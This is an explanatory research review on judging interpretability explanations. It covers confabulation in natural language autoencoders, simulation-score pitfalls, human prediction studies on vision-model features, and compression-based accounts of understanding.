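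Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, needed because a plain copy of the target has never received such a vector as input and writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer. The team showed Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the corresponding vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the guesses. Claude had no access to the vectors, so its guesses were summaries of the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness". The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

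In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes explanations and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. In the versions for openly available models, it writes several explanations of each vector, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

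A simulator predicts one feature's activation at every token of a new text, whereas an NLA's reconstructor estimates the whole activation vector, which can have thousands of entries, at a single token. A high FVE therefore doesn't show that anyone can predict how a particular feature will respond to new text. Both methods treat a text as good if another model can get the right numbers from it. Anthropic counts an NLA's explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

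The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer ended up writing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes a similar system developed independently, also notes that this kind of training produces whatever text helps rebuild the vector, which need not be a faithful explanation.

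### False claims in accurate reconstructions

Even readable explanations contain many specific false claims, which researchers call confabulations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, the explanation included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

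As in these examples, false claims usually fit the subject of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims against the text and found that those about themes were true more often than those about specifics. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Anthropic, which has used NLAs to audit new models, therefore advises people to read explanations for their themes and to check anything important by other means. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

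All of these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. They don't measure how often an explanation is right about what the target is doing with the text, and nobody has known correct answers to check that against.

Training did not make confabulations rarer, even though false claims should give a reconstructor little help. The team tested how much claims helped by deleting them one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the results for individual texts were noisy. But deleting a false claim that fitted the subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim, so some false claims were useful.

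Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a worse pattern when they repeated the training on three openly available models. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims and the number of faults in the writing both rose. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for such models. In each one, more than three-quarters of the claims had no support in the text. Yet another language model, given only the explanation, picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

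One of their examples suggests how a false claim can be useful. The original text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader could correctly infer that the text reveals someone's real name, and two of the invented surnames resemble the true one.

A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, measured how much an NLA for a larger model, Qwen 3.6-27B, depended on details of this kind. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations had no support in the text. Replacing these specifics, both true and false, with others of the same kind, such as one city with another, lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average. Rewriting the topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The reconstructor evidently relied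 more on the specifics than on the themes. This doesn't prove that it relied on the false ones, because the true 10% or so might account for much of the drop.

### An autoencoder trained on false statements

In July 2026, researchers posted a more direct test on a forum. They used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The control had the usual warm start, based on Claude's honest guesses. For the other's warm start, they asked Claude to write statements that were related to each text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on *arpilleras*, a kind of Latin American textile picture, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

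After training, the researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim was plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Honest warm start (control) | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

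After reinforcement learning, the NLA with the false start conveyed almost as much information about the vectors as the control did. The training hadn't made its text much more truthful, and 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

The control wasn't truthful either. More than 92% of its claims were implausible by the end, and it had become less truthful during reinforcement learning. This result is probably not specific to the experiment, since Lek and colleagues, using a different judge, found 93% of claims unsupported in the NLA that Anthropic released for the same model. The comparison is therefore between mostly false text and almost entirely false text, and it doesn't show how a mostly truthful NLA would have performed.

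The false explanations also contained some truth, which the percentages don't show. Even when told to make everything up, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. For example, the advertisement broke off at "wheat", and Claude's false account of it also ended with a passage about that word. The final token seems to be the most important thing for an explanation to include. Earlier work had found that deleting an explanation's last paragraph, which usually concerns the final token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs made hardly any difference. An NLA trained on last paragraphs alone still reached an FVE of 0.67.

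The researchers offer two hypotheses for how the reconstructor can succeed when a description contains false claims. The first is that a few true fragments, especially the final token, are enough to rebuild the vector fairly well, and the false claims are mostly padding. The second is that the false claims depend on the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn to work backwards from them. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about court cases, the falsehood indicates which kind of text it was. The researchers compare this with subliminal learning, in which a language model that prefers a certain animal generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the same preference.

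The results of deleting paragraphs favour the true-fragments hypothesis. The swaps in the experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B also changed quotations, some of which may have included the last words of the text, so the experiment's apparent support for the regular-falsehoods hypothesis is uncertain. Both hypotheses could be partly right.

In a companion experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's honest guesses. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Because it was the same for every vector, it used up limited space without carrying information about any of them. Training removed this uninformative text but left in text that was merely false.

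The study tested one small and rather old model, used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version, and relied on a single language model to judge the claims. Larger NLAs may work better. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often than the control, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The comparison is loose because the models and judges differed, but it gives no reason to treat a higher FVE as a sign of more truthful text.

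### Information without truth

Someone who knows that a clock is always exactly an hour slow can use it to tell the correct time, but a visitor who trusts it will be an hour behind. The clock carries full information about the time, but only for people who know how to decode it.

The same is true of text. Suppose that someone exchanged the words "film" and "fish" in every explanation an NLA wrote. The new explanations would carry exactly as much information about the activation vectors as the old ones. In the notation of information theory,

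$$I(h;\,\pi(z)) = I(h;\,z)$$

where $I$ is the amount that knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the vector, and $\pi$ is any rewording that never gives two different texts the same new wording. A reconstructor trained on the new explanations could learn to do as well as before, but a person who read them would think that *Casablanca* was a fish. Real NLAs don't exchange words so neatly, partly because the warm start and the penalty keep the verbalizer close to normal English. The example shows only that reconstruction can't be what makes the text true.

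Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw a related distinction between identifying a state and characterising it. They imagine an explanation that a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs, while the second describes what the state does. If someone replaced the second part with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. Researchers would have to intervene to find out which claim was true, for example by steering the model with an edited explanation and observing what it did.

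Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with a vector that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The true statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but it doesn't improve the reconstructor's best guess. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and the guess is "right". With all four directions possible, the squared errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. If only left and right remain, the squared errors are 0 and 4, which also average 2. A verbalizer would get no reward for this statement, although it would help a person a great deal.

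Lek and colleagues therefore designed a different reward, based on how well the explanation helps a model remove noise from a copy of the vector. In that task, ruling out the vertical directions does help. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for one model, from 78% to 61% for a second and from 81% to 73% for a third, while the explanations remained about as useful for answering questions. The forum post on Qwen 3.6-27B tried a simpler remedy, a bonus for names and numbers that occur in the text. The share that matched the text rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE hardly changed. The bonus only checks for matching words, so a false sentence could still earn it by including a name from the text. Both results suggest that good reconstruction did not depend on the falsehoods, which the original training did little to discourage.

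Researchers don't usually train the simulator together with the model that writes the descriptions, so the two can't develop a private code. But a false description can still help the simulator predict activations. Suppose that a model describes the film-title feature as "mentions of Humphrey Bogart". A simulator might associate Bogart with old films and predict a high activation at "Casablanca", even in a sentence that doesn't mention the actor. This would raise the description's score, although a person who took the description literally would expect a strong activation at "Bogart" and none at "Casablanca". If researchers generate many descriptions and keep the one that scores best, they will sometimes choose a false but helpful description over an accurate one.

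### Controls that could tell them apart

Researchers can't tell from a simulation score alone which of these things has happened, but they can by comparing scores. The simplest comparison is with the simulator's score on the same text with no description. Poché and colleagues' results show why this is necessary, since the simulator could get a seemingly impressive score of 0.7 from the class names alone.

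In a stricter comparison, Lek and colleagues gave their reader model an explanation of a closely related text in which the answer was different. If the original text was "Alice lent Bob a book" and the question was who lent it, the substitute explanation came from "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that conveys only that someone lent a book does equally well in either case, so it gets no credit. Explanations improved on this measure early in training, even as they became less truthful, which is good evidence that they carried specific information and not just a general topic.

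Researchers could do the same for a feature. Suppose that a simulator scores 0.90 with the description "film titles", 0.30 with no description and 0.80 with "names of film actors". The description raised the score by 0.60, but most of that gain came from directing the simulator to sentences about films, and only 0.10 depended on the difference between titles and actors. The researchers would have good evidence that the feature has something to do with films, and much weaker evidence that it responds to titles in particular. Scoring a bare list of activating words would also be useful, as a counterpart to the explanations that only translated the hidden labels. If the list did as well as the description, the simulator might just be matching words.

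NLAs do badly at distinguishing a correct explanation from a wrong one that closely resembles it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA's own reconstructor to judge which of two explanations fitted a vector better. The correct explanation scored better than explanations of other vectors in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent alternative that differed in one false claim, it scored better only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points. Since guessing would give 50%, and there were only 35 of these comparisons, the reconstructor may have been doing no better than chance. The test also treats the NLA's own explanation as the correct one, although it probably contained some confabulations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a similar check, reversing one claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. It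 notes that a large drop shows that the reconstructor depends on the wording of the claim, not that the claim is true.

Paraphrasing can reveal whether a description works as a private code. If it depends on some peculiarity in its wording, the score should fall sharply when the same meaning is expressed in other words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing NLA explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. When Denamganaï had a model not involved in the training rewrite the explanations, the loss was just 2.1% of the loss from switching to another vector's explanation. The NLAs in these tests were therefore communicating mainly through the ordinary meanings of their words. Passing this test shows that a description's meaning matters to the simulator, but not that the description is accurate. A false description is still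 false when paraphrased, and "mentions of Humphrey Bogart" would still pass if reworded as "references to the actor who played Rick".

Using a different simulator also helps, because a second model is unlikely to share a private code with the first. It helps less against shortcuts that most language models would take. Three of the simulators Poché and colleagues tested came from different companies but made the same prediction about 85% of the time, probably because they had much the same knowledge of the task. Their agreement was therefore poor evidence that any of them had used the explanation. Ideally, the second simulator would differ from the first in both its developer and its prior knowledge of the subject.

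That is one reason to include human readers. A person given "mentions of Humphrey Bogart" will probably look for Bogart, and can say afterwards which words in the description led to each prediction. Researchers could also ask readers what they now believe about the feature, then check those beliefs on new text. This would catch a false description that happened to produce good predictions, which no simulation score can do. But people need the same controls as language models. Someone who has looked at hundreds of features may be able to guess which word in an excerpt is the important one, so one group of readers should make predictions without a description and another with the wrong one.

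## What people's predictions reveal about their understanding

People can take shortcuts just as language-model simulators do, so a person who correctly predicts a feature's activations may not understand it. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on networks that process images. In these experiments, people usually learn about a feature from example pictures instead of a written description, then predict how it will respond to a new picture.

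### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a forced-choice test that later studies copied. Participants see nine images that strongly activate a feature and nine that activate it least. From these examples, they have to pick which of two new images, one from each end of the range, strongly activates the feature. Guessing would give a score of 50%. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images generated to activate the feature. Without examples, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment, people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't.

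Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they didn't know how the participants had done it. The score of 92% may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. One clue is that three participants said the least activating images had played an important part in their decisions.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, explain why those images matter. In one trial, participants could find the answer more easily by working out that the feature had nothing to do with monkeys than by working out what it responded to. Similarly, with text, someone who has noticed that a feature ignores tax forms could correctly choose a cinema programme over another tax form without realising that the feature responds to film titles.

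The team tried to block this shortcut by choosing least activating images that showed the same kinds of object as the strongly activating ones. Average scores hardly changed. After looking through the new trials, the team judged that the fix had only partly worked, so the steady scores are only weak evidence that few people had been using the shortcut.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) retested two networks from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each feature's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal almost nothing about what the feature responds to, so participants should have scored about 50% if the test measured only understanding. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials)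 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials). With that many trials, neither result is likely to be luck.

The shortcut therefore helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32, which makes their original scores of 83% and 80% hard to compare. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking.

The reversal depends on the method of correction, though. Suppose that people answer a share $u$ of the trials from understanding and always get these right, and that on the rest they do only as well as the baseline $b$. Their score $s$ is then

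$$s = u + (1-u)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

This gives $0.23/0.40 \approx 0.58$ for ResNet-50 and $0.264/0.464 \approx 0.57$ for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. Under either correction, the original three-point lead is no reason to think people understood ResNet-50's features better. Even after either correction, ruling things out doesn't explain much of the participants' success, so most of them probably learned something from the strongly activating images.

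*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) raises a different possibility, that people predict a feature correctly only because their way of reading the examples happens to suit it. For every feature they get right, there is another possible feature that the same method would get wrong. This is a mathematical point about possible features, and it doesn't show how often real networks contain features that the method would get wrong. But it means that success with one feature is weak evidence that the method would work on the next.

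### Pointing and naming

For their main study, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that had no wrong image to rule out. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision models. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained to classify labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers use as a base for many tasks. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers picked the three features that contributed most to a model's classification of it.

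Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that all strongly activated the feature, along with heatmaps of where in each photograph the feature responded. In the first task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. A click scored 50 where the activation was average and 100 where it was strongest. In the second task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in that description from 1 to 5.

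The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To score plausibility, they used a separate model that compares text with images to measure how well each description matched the parts of the photographs where the feature responded most. To score agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

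| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Models whose features people could point to also tended to have features that people could describe. Across the six models, pointing scores correlated with plausibility at 0.84 and with agreement at 0.82. Colin and colleagues therefore suggest that one of the tasks might be enough in future studies. That may be reasonable for ranking models, although six models is a small sample.

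These correlations compare averages, so they don't show that the two abilities go together for any single feature. Suppose two models have ten features each. In the first, people can locate eight features and name eight, but the two they can't locate are not the two they can't name, so they can do both for only six. In the second, they can locate five features and name only the other five, so they can do both for none. The averages are still perfectly correlated, because people do better on both tasks with the first model.

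Colin and colleagues show examples of features that people could locate but not name, and of others that they could name but not locate. A hypothetical feature of the first kind might respond to a particular kind of curved, shiny edge, which people can spot in a new photograph but have no word for. One of the second kind might respond to birthday parties, which are easy to name, but participants wouldn't know whether to click on the cake, the balloons or the children. This explanation fits the finding that models whose features responded in small, well-defined areas did better on both tasks.

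A person who can locate a feature but not name it has learned something about it. On de Regt's view of understanding as a skill, this is at least part of what understanding requires. But the person would struggle to work out what the feature should do in an unfamiliar kind of picture, or to tell a colleague what to look for. A person who can name the feature but not locate it has a phrase they can't apply reliably.

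A name for a feature can also be right but too broad. One feature in the study seems to respond to a stingray's bulging eyes. The scoring model gave "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" the same score on whole photographs, and the more exact description scored higher only on close-ups of the area where the feature responded. A participant who thought "stingray" would pass most forced-choice trials, but might click on the tail instead of the eyes.

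Even the close-ups can't show that a description is right. The scoring model compares the words only with the pictures, not with the feature itself, so a description can fit the pictures for the wrong reason, as "names of ingredients" fitted the recipes. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct way to check people's descriptions against the features.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. On average, people were most confident about DINOv2, but of the six models it came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Average confidence differed between models by at most 0.3 points on the five-point scale, so this one case is weak evidence. But confidence was also only weakly correlated with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). The DINOv2 result matters in practice because some researchers have treated its features as a reference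 for what interpretable features look like.

### Right predictions and the wrong rule

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 200 participants' predictions with the participants' own accounts of the rule behind them. The participants predicted how an AI would classify a series of jagged line graphs. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew its rule exactly. It put a graph in class A if one short stretch contained a peak, and in class B if that stretch contained a valley. The rest of the graph had random ups and downs of about the same size, which made the important stretch hard to find by eye. As an explanation, a coloured band marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used.

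For one group, the band covered the right stretch completely. For the others, it was shifted to overlap the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone had 20 practice graphs with feedback and then 20 test graphs without it. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
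| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

More correct explanations did not reliably lead to better predictions. People clearly did better with a perfect band than with one that overlapped by 70% or 55%. But any difference between 70% and 55% was too small to matter, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with a perfect band, one group of participants stayed close to guessing, while another did very well.

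With the perfect band, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test graphs correctly. Only 12 of those 23 named the right rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain these scores, because someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. Even if all 51 had guessed, we would expect fewer than one such score.

Baer and colleagues suggest that these participants may have learned how to use the band without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule, or may have known the rule but couldn't put it into words. Short written answers are also hard to judge, and the two people who coded them initially disagreed about 27 of the 200. The result therefore shows that good predictions, on their own, don't reveal which rule a person has in mind, but it doesn't prove that nine people predicted well without understanding.

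Of the 17 people who named the right rule when the band overlapped by 85%, nine still got fewer than 16 graphs right. Some of them may have known what to look for but looked in the wrong place because the band was misplaced.

Baer and colleagues conclude that prediction is only one component of understanding. They draw on Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that researchers should think of understanding in terms of several human abilities. On this view, the nine participants had one of these abilities and apparently lacked another, so there may be no simple answer to whether they "really" understood the AI.

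The participants' own opinions wouldn't have settled the question either. With the perfect band, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With overlaps of 70% and 55%, when most people's accuracy was close to chance, 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the band was perfect, but mostly hardly at all when it wasn't. A researcher relying on such ratings would therefore learn least from them when an explanation was faulty.

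The study concerned an AI's decisions, not a feature's activations, and it used a single simple rule and an AI that never made mistakes. Participants could also see the coloured band throughout the test, whereas someone who understands a feature should be able to predict its activations without that kind of help.

### What a fuller test would add

If understanding consists of several abilities, a test should cover more of them. One is transfer, which means applying what one has learned to cases unlike the examples. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a mild version of this in 2023. They kept the examples the same but asked about images slightly less extreme than those that activated a feature most and least. Accuracy fell sharply, and the features that people had first found easiest did not always stay easy. Participants had learned something about the strongest responses but much less about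 the feature's ordinary behaviour. A similar test for the film-title feature could use texts that activate it moderately, or film titles in a language absent from the examples.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested people on contrast cases, which are pairs that differ in only one respect. They made two copies of an image that strongly activated a feature and covered a different part of each with a square patch. Participants had to say which copy still activated the feature more. They were right 60% of the time without examples to guide them and 66% to 68% of the time with examples. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered would have given the right answer 63% of the time. Even the two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the other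 participants.

These scores are far below the 92% in the original forced-choice test, although the two experiments differed in other ways too. The scores are probably lower because the idea "dogs" is enough to choose between a dog and a bus, but not to decide whether the dog's head or its body matters. For the film-title feature, a good contrast would be "we watched Casablanca" and "we visited Casablanca", since "Casablanca" is a title only in the first.

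A third ability is spotting errors. Researchers could show someone ten predicted activations and ask which one is wrong and why. Someone who relies on a vague sense of familiarity might find the error but would struggle to say what the activation should have been. Researchers could also ask the person to find a mistake in a written description, which is closer to what researchers do when they check a language model's work.

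The last test is teaching. A person who has studied a feature could write instructions for someone who has never seen the examples, and the second person would then make the predictions. The test would need the same control groups as tests of descriptions. Unlike in Krenn and colleagues' teaching test, researchers would score the result against the network's actual activations, so fluent but mistaken instructions would be less likely to pass. Researchers should also let the teacher use pictures or sample texts, because a person who can locate a feature but not name it might teach it well by choosing good examples.

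## Whether a short description that predicts well captures the feature

A person can teach someone else about a feature only if what they know is short enough to learn. Some writers think this explains what understanding is. In an essay for The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes a theory as a short description that accounts for a much larger body of observations. Because it is short, people can keep it in mind and work out what it implies. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years using circles that moved on other circles. Zador argues that Newton barely improved on its accuracy, and that his advance was to explain the planets, the tides and falling apples with one law.

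If understanding is compression, a short description that predicts well might give people most of what there is to understand about a feature. The description "film titles", for example, looks like a small theory of a feature, since two words replace a list of thousands of activations.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, says that one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate mental representation. Just before an exam, logic students may be able to recite a 30-line proof that their teacher has never memorised, but the teacher understands it better because they can rebuild it from a few facts and rules. A schoolmate of Wilkenfeld's once memorised an entire proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

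On this view, someone who looks up activations in a table is like the student with the memorised proof. Wilkenfeld also denies that people understand much if they only know which button starts a program that makes the predictions, because their own minds don't generate the information. The definition counts only compression that a person can unpack, which addresses the worry that a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it.

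Suppose that 22 measurements follow a simple curve, with some random error in each. A complicated formula that passes through all 22 points may be shorter than the curve plus a list of 22 errors. Wilkenfeld concedes that the formula gives a better understanding of those 22 points and nothing else, while the curve gives a better understanding of how they fit into the wider world. Features raise the same problem, because in the recipes with dashed lists, "words after a dash" and "names of ingredients" are about equally short and fit equally well. Compressing those texts therefore gives no reason to prefer the true description.

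### Counting the bits

Wilkenfeld takes the measure of compression from statistics. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest version. The best hypothesis $H$ about some data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of the data once the reader has the hypothesis. The better the hypothesis fits, the shorter the second part becomes, because it only has to correct the hypothesis's errors. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present the sum as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the inputs, and Alice has to tell Bob the outputs.

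Suppose the inputs are a million tokens of text, and a feature is active on 1,000 of them. Alice wants to tell Bob which 1,000, ignoring how strong each activation is. Without a description, she has to pick out one set of 1,000 tokens from all the possible sets, which takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 11{,}400 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose that she first sends a description of 400 bits, enough for 50 characters at eight bits each. It has a precision of 0.64, meaning that 64% of the tokens it picks out are active, and a recall of 0.50, meaning that it picks out half of the active tokens. Bob uses it to mark 781 tokens, of which 500 are right and 281 are wrong. Alice then has to tell him which 281 marks to erase and which 500 tokens to add from the other 999,219. The whole message takes

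$$400 + \log_2\binom{781}{281} + \log_2\binom{999{,}219}{500} \approx 400 + 730 + 6{,}200 \approx 7{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

The corrections take about 6,900 bits, but the message is still 36% shorter than the plain list, even though the description misses half the cases. If the description had the same precision but found only one active token in 20, Alice's message would be about as long as the plain list. The feature is so rare that each token Bob can find for himself saves her about 11 bits, so a few dozen correct guesses save as many bits as the phrase takes to send.

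Compressing the activations therefore shows only that a description captures some regularity in them. The amount of compression also doesn't show how much understanding a reader gains. Alice would need a million bits to send Bob a yes or no for each of a million tokens. She could cut this by nearly 99% using only the fact that the feature is rarely active, but knowing that would hardly help Bob understand the feature. It would be more useful to know how far the best possible description could shorten the message, but no general method can establish this because, as Grünwald explains, no program can find the shortest description of every set of data.

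### Short for whom?

The 400 bits cover the words but not the knowledge Bob needs to use them. "Film titles" is a short description only for someone who knows a lot of films. If Bob knew none, Alice might have to send a list. Ten thousand titles of 15 characters each would take 1.2 million bits, more than a hundred times as many as listing the active tokens would take.

Grünwald discusses the general problem that the same hypothesis can be short in one code and very long in another. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the difference in length is at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when there is enough data. A similar argument can be made for concepts. Someone who learns about films once can use that knowledge on every feature related to films, so the learning needed per feature may be small. But this doesn't help a researcher who reads only one label, or one who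 meets a feature for which people have no concept yet.

Even descriptions in familiar words can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that English speakers disagree about whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 proposal for judging interpretability research, measures an explanation's conciseness by the number of bits needed to specify the features' activations. That is a sensible way to compare autoencoders, but it doesn't include the knowledge a reader needs to interpret the features' labels.

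Compression doesn't require a readable description. Yang and colleagues describe another scheme, in which Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and train them in the same way on each batch of outputs as it arrives. As the networks' predictions improve, Alice needs fewer bits to send each batch. By the end, Bob has a copy of her trained network, although she never sent it. Yang and colleagues calculate how many more bits this takes than encoding the same data with the finished network. In their experiments on image classifiers, this excess closely tracked how much worse the networks did on new images than on their training images, with correlations above 0.9. Compressing data this way therefore helps show how well a predictor will do on new data. But Alice could send Bob a feature's activations this way without either of them learning anything about the feature.

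### High scores for inaccurate descriptions

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested 300 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions, written by GPT-4, had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. The descriptions had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 on this test.

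To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for words that did activate the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fitted the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones.

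One neuron's description was "days of the week". It activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for colours, responded to "violet" and "pink" but not to "magenta". These descriptions weren't worthless. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, whereas descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero. But they were much less accurate than a simulation score of 0.8 suggests. (The test gave rare words the same weight as common ones, so the figures for ordinary text could differ, and the calculation with Alice and Bob is only an illustration.)

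The F1 scores also had a correlation of only 0.1 with the original simulation scores, partly because all 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1 and so varied little. But a researcher who keeps only the descriptions that score above 0.8 faces the same narrow range, and the simulation score would hardly help them pick out the accurate ones.

### Errors that rarely show up

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to explain how an inaccurate description can get a high score. The neuron activates only on "2000", but its description covers "2001" as well. In the version of the simulation test with five strongly activating texts and five random ones, the first five all contain "2000", so the description gets them right. The error can show up only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of this is

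$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005$$

The description would get a perfect score in about 199 out of 200 tests, even though half of what it covers is wrong. Researchers would need about 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of catching the mistake, or they could catch it by writing one test sentence that contains "2001".

The two-part measure does better here if calculated on enough text. A million tokens make about 15,600 texts of 64 tokens, and about 16 of these would contain "2001". If the neuron activated 1,000 times, Alice would need about 115 bits to correct the 16 false alarms. She could avoid these corrections by deleting "or 2001" from the description, which would also make it shorter.

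But the more accurate description won't always do better by this measure. Suppose that "2000" also fails to activate the neuron in some unusual context, and that Alice needs 20 more characters, or 160 bits, to describe the exception. If it affects only five tokens in a million, correcting them one by one takes fewer bits, so the best description by this measure leaves the exception out. That is reasonable if the aim is to summarise the neuron's usual behaviour. But the sum weights errors by how often they occur, regardless of how much they matter.

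### Better tests since 2023

Tests have become larger since then, but size alone doesn't help much with rare cases. In a typical recent test, a language model classifies 100 passages per feature, half of which activate the feature. By the same arithmetic, 50 random passages would have only about a 5% chance of including "2001", and a single mistake would lower the accuracy by one percentage point.

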